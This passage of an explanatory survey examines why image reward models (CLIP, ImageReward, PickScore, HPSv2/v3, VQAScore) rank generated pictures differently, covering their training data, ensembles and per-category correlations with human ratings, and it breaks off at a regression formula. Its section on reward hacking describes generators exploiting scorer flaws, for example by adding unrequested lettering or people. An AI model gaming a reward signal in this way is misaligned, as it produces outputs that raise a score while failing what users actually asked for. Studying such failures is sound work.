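# Disagreement between reward models for generated images, and ensembles as a response

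## What reward models for images are and what it means for them to disagree

A reward model for images is a learned function that takes a text prompt and a picture generated from it and returns a single number, used in place of a person's judgment of the picture. When asking people would be too slow or expensive, developers use reward models to compare image generators, pick the best of many pictures, guide a generator as it makes a picture, and train the generator itself. Several reward models are in common use, and they often rank the same pictures for the same prompt differently. A developer who relies on one model might therefore have made a different choice with another, and several models together might be more reliable than the best one alone.

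### Generators and the prompts they get wrong

A text-to-image generator has two inputs, the prompt and an array of random numbers known as noise. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, write the generator as a function G(ε, p) of noise ε and prompt p. Most current generators start from the noise and remove it over dozens of small steps until a picture remains. If no randomness is added during these steps, the same prompt and noise always give the same picture, as Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. Different noise gives a different picture, which may fit the prompt better or worse.

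How much the fit varies depends on the prompt. A compositional prompt specifies several objects together with their attributes, counts or relations, for instance "two brown dogs to the left of a red car". *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual failures: missing objects, colours on the wrong objects, wrong positions and wrong counts. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on GenEval, a benchmark that checks images with an object detector. The generator SDXL gets 98% of single-object prompts right, but only 15% of prompts about position and 23% of prompts that tie attributes to particular objects.

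Newer systems do far better on this test. *Flow-GRPO* raised another generator's overall score, that of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, from 63% to 95%, and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a successor at 97%. But Liu and colleagues trained on prompts from GenEval's own templates and used its checking rules as the reward, so the 95% is weaker evidence of how well the model handles prompts that people write freely.

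### Scores learned from comparisons

Many reward models for images are preference rewards, which learn from people's choices between pictures. For the reward model ImageReward, Xu, Liu and colleagues, in *ImageReward*, had annotators rank between four and nine pictures for each prompt, and obtained about 137,000 pairwise comparisons. They then fitted a network whose scores would account for those choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

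P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two pictures for the same prompt. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made.

Only the difference r_A − r_B appears in the formula, so adding 5 to the score of every picture for one prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of reward models for language, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues note that any reward model belongs to a family of equivalent ones, which differ by a constant C(x) that may depend on the prompt x. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the same fact as a formal proposition. The comparisons therefore fix only score differences within a prompt. If a picture of a castle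 scores 1.2 for its prompt and a picture of a cat scores 0.4 for another, the comparison data don't show that the castle is the better picture. Eisenstein and colleagues also warn that, when reward models are combined, the minimum or median of their scores is meaningless if their constants differ.

CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text, can also be used to score a picture by measuring how similar its representations of the prompt and the picture are. Question-based scorers such as VQAScore give a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) a question, typically whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, and turn the probability of the answer into a score. These scores have different scales and meanings, but each can be used to rank pictures.

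### Four uses of a score

Evaluation is the least demanding use of a reward model. Xu and colleagues ranked six generators by hand on 100 prompts from real users, then compared that order with the rankings from each model's average scores. ImageReward reproduced the human order exactly, while CLIP reached a rank correlation of 0.60 (Spearman's rho, for which 1 means identical order). But six generators are few to rank, and averaging over a thousand images smooths out errors on single images. On individual pairs from their test set, ImageReward matched the human choice 65% of the time and CLIP 55%, where chance would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another on about 71% of pairs.

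Best-of-N relies more on the single score. It generates N pictures for a prompt, each from a different draw of noise, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Ma and colleagues call the procedure random search and the scorers "verifiers", a term borrowed from work on language models. Adding a constant to all scores for the prompt doesn't change which picture is kept.

Noise optimization adjusts the noise to raise the score instead of relying on random draws. In *ReNO*, Eyring and colleagues calculate how a small change in the noise would change the score (the gradient), move the noise slightly in the direction that raises it, and generate the picture again. They repeat this up to 50 times, keeping the generator's own parameters fixed. The method needs a generator that produces its picture in one step, because gradients tend to explode or vanish when calculated back through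 many steps. It takes 20 to 50 seconds per image.

Neither kind of search guarantees a picture that matches the prompt. Kasaei and colleagues ran both with ImageReward as the only scorer, and in some of the cases they show, the chosen picture lacked an object the prompt had asked for: a blue book with noise optimization, and a blue cellphone with best-of-N sampling. Noise optimization can get stuck on a local peak, and best-of-N sampling can miss the good region altogether, but either search will also go wrong if the scorer ranks an incomplete picture first.

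Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. In the version that Liu and colleagues introduced for flow-matching models, the generator produces a group of pictures for one prompt and the reward model scores each. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then updates the generator to make pictures with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. Subtracting the average removes any constant that the reward model adds to every score for that prompt. A further penalty discourages the generator from moving far from its original state. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), this line of work has grown very rapidly since mid-2025. Errors in the reward model matter more here than in its other uses, because a bias in the training signal affects every picture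 the generator makes afterwards, whereas a bad choice in best-of-N spoils only one.

### Reward hacking and ensembles

Reward hacking occurs when a score rises under optimization while the quality it is supposed to measure stalls or falls. It is possible because every reward model only approximates human judgment, and a strong search will find pictures that the model scores wrongly. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on HPS, a preference reward, and got vivid, over-saturated pictures with objects in the wrong places. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports an audit of 205 failures that found two recurring problems in a generator after reinforcement learning: it added garbled lettering that the prompt had not requested, in one case on a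 napkin, and it drifted toward photorealism when the prompt called for another style.

Picking the highest-scoring picture can produce the effect without any training. *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) includes sample pictures in which the one scored highest by BLIP-2, a general vision-language model, gets worse as the pool grows from 16 candidates to 256. A larger pool contains more good pictures, but also more that the scorer overrates.

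An ensemble combines the scores of two or more reward models into one signal. The simplest way is to average them. Kim and colleagues also describe a variant that subtracts a variance penalty, which grows as the members' scores spread further apart. The hope is that the members err on different pictures, so that a more moderate score from one offsets an excessive score from another. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of image inpainting (filling in a missing part of a picture), reports results consistent with this. The preference reward HPSv2 favoured bright light and vivid colours, while PickScore, another preference reward, leaned the opposite way, and the ensemble fell between them. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of language reward models were more robust than single models but still rewarded bad outputs when every member had the same fault.

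### Disagreement as opposite order

Whether an ensemble can help depends on how its reward models differ, and their raw scores are a poor guide to that. Two reward models disagree about images A and B for a given prompt when they rank them in opposite orders, that is, when the difference in scores, r_A − r_B, is positive for one model and negative for the other. If one model gives A and B scores of 0.23 and 0.21, and another gives them 1.4 and 0.8, the models agree about this pair, because both rank A above B and would select it in a best-of-two contest.

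Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, extends this from one pair to a whole set. Take n pictures for one prompt, which form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Count the pairs that two scorers order the same way, subtract the pairs that they order oppositely, and divide by the total. If d is the share of oppositely ordered pairs and there are no ties, the remaining share is 1 − d, so

tau = (1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d, and therefore d = (1 − tau)/2.

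A tau of 1 means that the scorers agree on every pair. A tau of 0 means that they disagree on half of all pairs, as two unrelated scorers would on average, and a tau of 0.4 means that they disagree on 30% of pairs.

Tau doesn't show where in the ranking two scorers disagree. Suppose one scorer ranks five pictures A, B, C, D, E from best to worst. A second scorer with the order A, D, C, B, E reverses three of the ten pairs, so tau is 0.4. Best-of-five, which keeps only the top picture, selects A under either scorer. The order B, D, A, C, E also reverses three pairs and gives a tau of 0.4, but it changes the selected picture from A to B.

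Ties complicate the conversion, and some scorers produce them often. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures in which one had a visible defect, such as a distorted object, and the other did not. Grounding DINO, an object detector used as a reward, gave both pictures the same score in 143 of those pairs. A tied pair counts as neither agreement nor disagreement. Ties also affect correlations between a scorer and human labels. Kim and colleagues average three labels per picture, each 0, 0.5 or 1, so the human score can take only seven values and many pairs must tie. With those ties, (1 − tau)/2 is no longer the exact share of opposite orderings.

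### Two image pairs

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark to test reward models, and they show two examples from it, one where the scorers disagree and one where they agree. Each example has one prompt and two pictures. Three annotators judged whether each picture matched the prompt, and the majority labelled one picture good and the other bad.

| Prompt | Human label | CLIP | BLIP-2 | ImageReward | PickScore |
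|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an apple and a deer | good | 0.379 | 0.387 | 0.800 | 0.227 |
| an apple and a deer | bad | 0.360 | 0.458 | 1.453 | 0.208 |
| a book and a teddy bear | good | 0.324 | 0.386 | 1.288 | 0.223 |
| a book and a teddy bear | bad | 0.352 | 0.417 | 1.459 | 0.225 |

The labels concern faithfulness, meaning how fully a picture shows what the prompt asks for. Annotators were instructed to prioritize that and consider image quality only where it was poor enough to affect the match. A preference reward that scores an attractive but incomplete picture higher may therefore be roughly consistent with its training data, yet still be unsuitable for a prompt with two objects. Kim and colleagues chose these pairs to illustrate failures, so the pairs can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

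For the apple and the deer, the scorers split two against two. CLIP and PickScore give the good picture a higher score, while BLIP-2 and ImageReward favor the bad one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, ImageReward's gap of 0.653 corresponds to a prediction that about 66% of people would prefer the bad picture. Cases like this make an ensemble attractive because two of the four scorers rank the pictures correctly, but combining the scores doesn't easily recover the correct order. A majority vote ends in a tie, and adding the raw scores gives 1.793 for the good picture and 2.479 for the bad one, largely because ImageReward's scores spread over a much wider range than PickScore's and outweigh them in the sum.

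For the book and the teddy bear, all four scores are higher for the bad picture, though PickScore's margin is only 0.002. The models therefore agree by the definition above, but all four are wrong by the human label. Any weighted average with positive weights must also rank the bad picture higher, as must the minimum, the median and a majority vote. A variance penalty could reverse the order if the four scores happened to lie further apart for the bad picture than for the good one, but that would be luck, since none of the four scorers ranks the pair correctly.

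## Why reward models rank the same images differently

CLIP, BLIP-2, ImageReward and PickScore split two against two over an apple and a deer, although all four scored the same pictures against the same prompt. The disagreement therefore came from differences between the scorers. Developers train different preference rewards on choices made by different people under different instructions. Scorers also differ in how they combine the prompt and the picture, and in how much weight they give to beauty and accuracy. Some give higher scores to a particular look or kind of face, regardless of the prompt.

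### Whose choices the scorers learned from

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compares the datasets behind the best-known preference rewards, and *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how several of them were created. The datasets differ in size and in other ways.

| Reward model | Human choices | Who made them | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
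| ImageReward | about 137,000 | annotators recruited through a data company | match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then overall rank |
| PickScore | about 584,000 | anonymous users of a web app | which picture they preferred for their own prompt |
| HPSv2 | about 798,000 | annotators, ten per item | match and image quality, with quality taking precedence |
| HPSv3 | about 1.17 million | 9 to 19 screened annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | aesthetics, match with the prompt and coherence |

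Instructions like these can produce opposite labels for the same pair. Suppose the prompt asks for two brown dogs beside a red car. One image shows exactly that in flat light, and the other shows a single dog and the car at sunset. An annotator for HPSv2, who had to put image quality first, would tend to choose the sunset. An annotator for ImageReward, who had to rate the match with the prompt before ranking the images, might well choose the two dogs. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) links this procedure to ImageReward's placing more emphasis than PickScore on alignment with the prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes a scorer trained on a larger collection of about 5 million votes from a public leaderboard.

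People also disagree when they follow the same instructions. Xu and colleagues found that two of their annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs. Two scorers that each reproduced one annotator perfectly would therefore rank about 35% of pairs in opposite orders, giving a Kendall's tau of about 0.31, with no technical fault in either scorer. Real reward models learn from many annotators, which averages out some of the individual variation.

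Ma, Shui and colleagues report an average "convergence" among annotators of 59.9% for HPSv2's dataset and 76.5% for their own. Part of that increase comes from selection. To qualify, annotators had to match professional artists' verdicts on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, and the artists had reached only 80% convergence. For training, the team kept only the annotated pairs on which confidence between annotators exceeded 95%. This filtering makes the labels more consistent but removes most of the cases in which reasonable people differ, so the higher agreement isn't evidence that the labels are closer to what any given user wants.

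The effect of the data appears when each scorer has to predict choices from another scorer's dataset. Ma, Shui and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent, on four test sets:

| Reward model | ImageReward's test set | PickScore's test set | HPSv2's test set | HPSv3's test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
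| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

PickScore beats HPSv2 by 6.7 points on its own test set and trails it by 3.5 points on HPSv2's. HPSv3 has the highest figure in every column here, but its largest lead is on its own test set, where it is 11.6 points ahead of HPSv2. (The paper's text gives this lead as 19.3%, which doesn't match its table.) HPSv3's dataset also extends HPSv2's, so its 85.4% on HPSv2's test set isn't a fully independent result. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports lower figures for HPSv3, 67.3% on PickScore's test set and 74.0% on HPSv3's own.

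The accuracies of two scorers limit how often they can disagree. When they rank a pair of images in opposite orders, exactly one of them matches the human choice, so the share of such pairs must be at least the difference between their accuracies and at most the sum of their error rates. For HPSv2 and HPSv3 on the last test set, these limits are 11.6% and 57.8%. If their errors were independent, the share would be about 42%. The limits are too wide to show how much two scorers have in common, so measuring that requires comparing their rankings directly.

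### From words and pixels to a number

CLIP has two encoders that work independently. One turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the other does the same for the picture, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The phrases "a red car and a brown dog" and "a brown car and a red dog" contain the same words, so CLIP can tell them apart only if both encoders record which colour belongs to which object, which is called binding. CLIP's training does little to encourage this, because the task is to match a picture with its own caption among the captions of other pictures, and the right words in any order are usually enough for that. PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP and keep this design.

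ImageReward builds on BLIP, a model that combines text and image earlier. Cross-attention lets the representation of each word draw on particular regions of the picture, and a small network turns the combined features into a score. The score can therefore reflect which object is red, although training preserves this information only as far as it helps predict people's choices. HPSv3 takes this approach further by placing its small network on top of Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that processes the sentence and the picture together.

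Two experiments changed the underlying model while keeping the training data fixed. Xu and colleagues' scorer was 63.0% accurate when built on CLIP and 65.1% when built on BLIP. Ma, Shui and colleagues found a larger difference on their own test set, where accuracy was 63.5% with CLIP and 76.9% with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL. But the 2-billion-parameter version reached only 66.3% on that test set and did worse than CLIP on the other three. So the gain seems to depend on model size at least as much as on design. Neither experiment isolates binding, because the image pairs test general preference.

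HPSv3 also differs in its output, estimating an average score and a spread for each image. Training applies the Bradley–Terry formula across the range of scores these imply, so pairs with doubtful labels have less influence on the result. This change raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8% on PickScore's test set, but only from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPSv3's own.

VQAScore uses a vision-language model's probability of answering "Yes" to "Does this figure show {prompt}?". The model reads the prompt as an ordered sentence, so swapping "red" and "brown" can change the answer. It is not fine-tuned on human preference data, so the score reflects how well the picture matches the text more than how beautiful it is. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) finds a trade-off between predicting human preferences and visual reasoning, and none of the existing preference-trained scorers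 it tested was strong at both. VQAScore and a preference reward may therefore disagree about a compositional prompt even when they build on similar vision-language models.

An object detector handles binding explicitly. A program translates the prompt into a list of checks, such as two dogs, one car, and dogs on the left. The detector looks for each object and draws a box around it, and the program counts the boxes and compares their positions. A separate classifier usually judges colour. This method keeps only the relations that the checks specify and ignores the rest of the prompt, including style, mood and action. The components also introduce errors. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a detector-based judge performed unevenly on prompts with colours, and replacing its colour classifier with an unrelated one didn't remove the problem.

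Scorers built in similar ways can also make similar mistakes. The same paper used one vision-language model to pick images and a second to judge the picks. The judge passed many images that people rejected as wrong, and a judge of the same size from a different model family did the same. Two scorers with different developers and training data may therefore agree more often than their accuracy warrants.

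Detectors and yes-or-no questions often produce ties because they allow only a few different scores. Three checks give four possible totals, and a rule that requires every check to pass gives only two. If a generator passes such a rule with probability p, two independent pictures tie with probability p² + (1 − p)². Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had a GenEval score of 63% before Liu and colleagues trained it further, and 95% afterwards. At those pass rates, the formula gives ties on 53% and about 90% of pairs. Real prompts vary in difficulty, which makes ties even more common. As generators improve, a detector-based scorer therefore separates fewer of their pictures, while a preference reward still ranks them all.

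Vision-language models have a similar problem when they rate one picture at a time, since they can give both pictures in a pair the same score. Kao and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B this way on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferences between images. It scored the better picture higher in 26.5% of pairs, and its accuracy was 58.0% when each tie counted as half a success. The 31.5-point difference is half the share of ties, so about 63% of pairs were tied. The model was right on about 72% of the remaining pairs. Scorers such as VQAScore, which use the probability that a model answers "yes", mostly avoid exact ties, but a gap between 0.97 and 0.98 may not mean much.

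### Attractive, faithful or free of defects

A single score combines several qualities, and people don't weigh them equally. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2026), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of pictures from 14 open generators. They rated each pair overall and separately for aesthetics, visual artifacts, anatomy, composition (whether objects are where the prompt puts them), style, and object adherence (whether the requested objects are there). The overall rating correlated strongly with every attribute except object adherence.

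This suggests that a scorer trained on overall choices will learn relatively little about whether the requested objects are in the picture. Object adherence may correlate weakly with the overall rating because people care little about it, or because modern generators include the right objects in both pictures of most pairs, so it seldom decides a comparison even if people care about it a great deal. The study doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, a preference dataset of this kind contains few examples from which a scorer could learn that a missing object matters.

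Only one person rated each pair, so the researchers had to estimate agreement between raters from the ratings of whole generators rather than single pairs. They also compared part of the data with ratings from college students. The correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.88 depending on the attribute, so the results are less likely to reflect tastes peculiar to AI researchers.

Parthasarathy and colleagues then compared existing scorers with the overall human ratings. PickScore had the highest correlation, at 0.50. Two older general-purpose models came next, GPT-4o at 0.46 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.41, followed by HPSv2 and ImageReward at 0.40 each and VQAScore at 0.36. VQAScore's low correlation is expected if overall ratings depend less on faithfulness than on other qualities, so it doesn't show that VQAScore measures faithfulness poorly. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings, unlike the human ones,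 object adherence correlated highly with the overall rating. The model could therefore agree with people on many pairs for different reasons, which would lead it to disagree with them on others.

Extra detail is another point on which scorers diverge. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025), argue that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP mark down pictures that contain more than the prompt mentions. They divide the information in a picture v into the part it shares with the prompt t and the part it adds:

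I(v) = I(v; t) + I(v | t)

They then approximate CLIP's score as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain picture that shares 3 of them and adds 1 of its own scores 3/√(4 · 4) = 0.75. A richer picture that shares 3.5 and adds 6.5 scores 3.5/√(4 · 10) = 0.55, although it covers more of the prompt. The formula is more an analogy than a derivation, since CLIP's cosine doesn't literally measure information, but it gives a testable prediction.

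To test this, Ba and colleagues had a language model expand prompts from PickScore's dataset, then generated pictures from them with newer generators. They compared each of these richer pictures with the one a user had originally preferred. CLIP scored the richer picture higher in 52.8% of cases and ImageReward in 58.0%. On ordinary pairs, where a user had chosen one picture over the other, CLIP had matched the user's choice 64.3% of the time and ImageReward 64.6%. Both models did worse on the richer pictures, as expected from the argument.

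The other two preference rewards fit the argument less well. PickScore scored the richer picture higher in 75.4% of cases, compared with 74.8% accuracy on ordinary pairs, and HPSv2 did so in 71.6%, compared with 67.0%. Both build on CLIP, so preference training seems to have offset much of the penalty. The richer picture also counts as better by construction, and no one judged the individual pairs. Ba and colleagues' own scorer scored it higher every time but matched only 64.7% of users' choices on ordinary pairs, so it may partly have learned to recognize the output of newer generators.

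Whether extra detail improves an image depends on the prompt. Kao and colleagues trained a generator with HPSv3 as the reward and prompted it for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. The generator added a person that the prompt didn't mention, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. On a compositional prompt like this one, a reward model that penalizes any addition may give the right score for the wrong reason, while one that rewards rich scenes may score an image too high, even if many people would find it attractive. Reward models also disagree about images with small visual defects, because some models are barely sensitive to them.

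### Tastes that override the prompt

Some reward model preferences persist even when the prompt asks for the opposite. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 300 ordinary image captions in *Position*, a paper that argues against aligning all image generators to one standard of beauty. A language model rewrote each caption to request qualities that people usually dislike, such as blur, poor lighting or clashing colours. Several generators then made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption, and each reward model scored both against the rewritten caption. A large vision-language model judged which picture fitted the rewritten caption better, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

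BLIP gave the higher score to the picture that better fit the prompt in 96.5% of pairs, CLIP in 91.3%, PickScore in 85.1% and ImageReward in 76.2%. HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, did so in 56.5% of pairs. HPSv3, the most accurate scorer on ordinary preferences, did so in only 38.1%, which is worse than chance. BLIP and CLIP were not trained on preferences, and their high accuracy shows that the prompts weren't too hard for models of this kind. HPSv3 more likely did badly because it had learned to prefer polished pictures.

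The F1 scores in the paper imply that the unpolished picture was the right answer in the great majority of pairs. A scorer that always favoured unpolished pictures would therefore have done very well, so BLIP's 96.5% does not measure its general skill. HPSv3's low figure is harder to dismiss, because it means HPSv3 usually scored the polished picture higher when the prompt had asked for something else.

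The same team ran a narrower test on emotions. They generated pictures of happy people, edited them to show anger, fear or sadness, and described the negative emotion in the prompt. HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. ImageReward reached 55%, 49% and 77%, and HPSv2 did better still, at 70%, 64% and 88%. In the test with unpolished pictures, ImageReward had been well ahead of HPSv2.1. The different version of HPSv2 may explain some of this reversal, but the reversal also suggests that a reward model can penalize angry faces heavily and blur only lightly, or the other way round.

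Guo and colleagues attribute HPSv3's bias to its training data. Nearly 89% of its annotators were between 18 and 40 years old, they had to agree with professional artists to qualify, and the developers discarded pairs on which annotators were divided. These are plausible causes, but Guo and colleagues didn't retrain HPSv3 without the filters to see whether the bias goes away.

Abdel Magid and colleagues looked for reward model biases about the people in a picture. They used the noise optimization method of Eyring and colleagues with five reward models and three generators, and recorded how the people changed as the score rose. They also included a control reward that only increases fine detail and is not learned from any dataset. Comparing the reward models with this control helps separate a model's own bias from changes that optimization would cause anyway.

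In the experiment on race, the optimization started from noise that produced an Asian, Black or Latino person, with a prompt that didn't mention race. After optimization with HPSv2, a classifier labelled the person White in 89% of cases on average across the three groups, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. For PickScore, the average calculated from the paper's transition rates is 21%, barely above the control's 20%. The classifier uses CLIP's image encoder, so the exact percentages may be imprecise, but this probably doesn't explain the gap between HPSv2 and PickScore.

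In another experiment, which measured sexualization, PickScore had the strongest effect. It raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as not safe for work by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. PickScore and HPSv2 have nearly opposite profiles on these two measures, so which bias a developer gets depends on which model they choose.

The researchers also scored sets of existing pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person. The scorers were more alike here. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". PickScore, VQAScore and CLIP showed smaller differences in the same direction, except that VQAScore ranked White people markedly lower on negative prompts. Scores for occupations also followed the share of women in each job in US labour statistics.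 When scorers have the same bias to different degrees, they will disagree on some pairs, but combining them can only dilute the bias, not cancel it.

### The strongest single judges

Multimodal RewardBench 2 can be used to compare all these types of scorer on pairs that none of them trained on. Kao and colleagues report that CLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore chose the better picture in 52.6% to 57.4% of cases. HPSv3 did so in 59.4%, and UnifiedReward, another preference-trained vision-language model, in 59.8%. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose Google model not specially trained for this task, reached 70.8% when it saw both pictures at once.

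The ranking also depends on the test. On HPSv3's own test set, HPSv3 scored 74.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 65.6%. HPSv3 is still the better choice for predicting how those annotators will choose, though Gemini 3 Flash did much better on unfamiliar pairs. Scorers with similar averages can also differ on parts of a benchmark. HPSv3 and UnifiedReward are 0.4 points apart on the whole benchmark, which draws on five sources. On the part from R2I-Bench, HPSv3 got 68.0% and UnifiedReward 56.8%, while on the part from EvalMuse, UnifiedReward was ahead by 2.9 points.

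Gemini's 70.8% accuracy comes from comparing pictures directly, which isn't always practical. Finding the best of 16 pictures in a knockout takes 15 comparisons, and noise optimization needs a score for a single picture and the gradient of that score. When Gemini 3 Flash rated pictures one at a time, its accuracy fell to 62.1%, with ties counted as half. Kao and colleagues recovered the loss with written criteria that they selected and weighted using only 256 human choices. The same model estimated the probability that a picture met each criterion, and the weighted sum of those probabilities reached 71.4% accuracy.

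## How reward models differ on compositional prompts

An average over many kinds of image pair can hide how unevenly reward models perform on compositional prompts. One model may detect misplaced colours well but judge positions poorly, while another does the reverse. To measure these differences, researchers need prompts sorted by type and human ratings of how well each image matches its prompt.

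### Eight kinds of demand

*T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sorts 8,000 prompts into eight categories of 1,000 each. For each category, the table gives an example and an error that a weak scorer is likely to miss.

| Demand | Example prompt | Error that a weak scorer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | a room with blue curtains and a yellow chair | the curtains are yellow and the chair is blue |
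| Shape | a rectangular clock and a long bench | the clock is round |
| Texture | a rubber ball and a plastic bottle | the bottle is glass |
| 2D position | a girl on the left of a horse | the girl is on the right |
| 3D position | a cat in front of a chair | the cat is behind the chair |
| Non-spatial relation | a man holding a guitar | the guitar leans against a wall |
| Counting | one pear and three knives | there are two knives |
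| Complex | a room with a blue chair, a black table, and yellow curtains | only the table has the wrong colour |

In every row the picture contains roughly the right things, which can be enough for a high score from a model that matches overall content. Huang and colleagues describe how this happens with a scorer that compares the prompt with a caption BLIP writes for the picture. The caption may mention a table, a chair and curtains but no colours, and then swapping the colours does not lower the score.

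How closely CLIP matches human ratings depends on the category of prompt. On colour prompts, CLIP's average scores ranked six generators in the same order as human ratings, except for one neighbouring pair. On shape prompts, the generator that people rated highest had the lowest average CLIP score.

Scorers that break the prompt into parts catch more of these errors, but they can differ in how heavily they penalize an error. B-VQA, which Huang and colleagues propose, uses a separate question for each object ("a green bench?", "a red car?") and multiplies the probabilities of "yes". DSG uses a longer list of questions and takes the share that the model answers correctly. Suppose the bench and the car get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one picture, and 0.4 each in another. Multiplying gives 0.09 and 0.16, so the second picture scores higher. Counting "yes" answers gives one out of two for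 the first picture and none for the second, so the first picture scores higher.

For 2D positions, Huang and colleagues apply a fixed rule to the output of an object detector. Under this rule, one object is to the left of another if the centre of its box is further left, the horizontal distance between the centres exceeds the vertical distance, and the boxes barely overlap. A picture of a girl leaning against a horse could fail the overlap condition even if everyone who saw it would agree that she is to the left of the horse.

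### Twelve scorers compared with human ratings

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari et al., 2025) tested 12 scorers against the human ratings from this benchmark. The ratings cover 300 pictures per category (25 prompts, with two pictures per prompt from each of six generators) and 2,400 in all. Three crowd workers rated each picture's match with its prompt from 1 to 5. The table gives Spearman correlations with these ratings for seven of the scorers. HPS is the predecessor of HPSv2. DA Score and TIFA are question-based, and DA Score focuses on whether each object has the right attributes.

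| Demand | ImageReward | HPS | PickScore | DA Score | TIFA | DSG | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.580 | 0.219 | 0.263 | **0.772** | 0.684 | 0.599 | 0.678 |
| Shape | **0.520** | 0.440 | 0.270 | 0.463 | 0.336 | 0.388 | 0.405 |
| Texture | **0.734** | 0.601 | 0.516 | 0.711 | 0.423 | 0.628 | 0.701 |
| 2D position | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.299 | 0.318 | 0.311 | 0.328 | **0.533** |
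| 3D position | 0.401 | 0.416 | 0.139 | 0.297 | 0.195 | **0.427** | 0.339 |
| Non-spatial relation | 0.512 | **0.535** | 0.432 | 0.453 | 0.351 | 0.470 | 0.495 |
| Counting | 0.484 | 0.471 | 0.337 | 0.462 | **0.526** | 0.469 | 0.473 |
| Complex | 0.424 | 0.270 | 0.167 | 0.488 | 0.519 | 0.411 | **0.638** |

Six scorers lead in at least one category. HPS has the lowest correlation of the seven in the table on colour and the highest on non-spatial relations. ImageReward beats every question-based scorer on shape and texture, so question-based scorers aren't always better at measuring faithfulness. Among the five scorers not in the table, correlations range from 0.22 to 0.55 for CLIP and BLIP-2 and from 0.26 to 0.69 for B-VQA. Aesthetic Score and CLIP-IQA, which score the image without the prompt, never exceed 0.20.

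VQAScore has the highest average correlation over the eight categories, 0.53, followed by ImageReward at 0.51. A developer who knew each prompt's category and always used the best scorer for it would average 0.59. That figure is optimistic because it uses the same data to choose the best scorers and to measure them. Choosing a scorer by category therefore seems to give a real but modest gain over using VQAScore for everything. Kasaei and colleagues later drew on these correlations for their image-search method CARINOX.

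The smaller gaps in the table mean little. With 300 independent pictures, a correlation of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.05, and these pictures aren't independent because they come from only 25 prompts. DSG's lead over HPS on 3D position (0.427 to 0.416) could easily be chance, though DA Score's lead over HPS on colour is unlikely to be. The correlations also depend on the software used. On colour, Huang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.796 for B-VQA, and Kasaei and colleagues report 0.610 for the same scorer on the same benchmark. For CLIP on shape, the two figures are 0.082 and 0.291. These differences are as large as many of the gaps between different scorers.

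The images limit how high some of the correlations can be. On non-spatial relations, five of the six generators had average human ratings above 95% of the maximum, so there was little variation for a scorer to predict. All six were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 2, or methods built on them.

### What the regression coefficients mean

Kasaei and colleagues also fitted a linear model for each category, which predicts the human rating from all 12 scores together:

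human rating ≈ b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + b₁₂s₁₂

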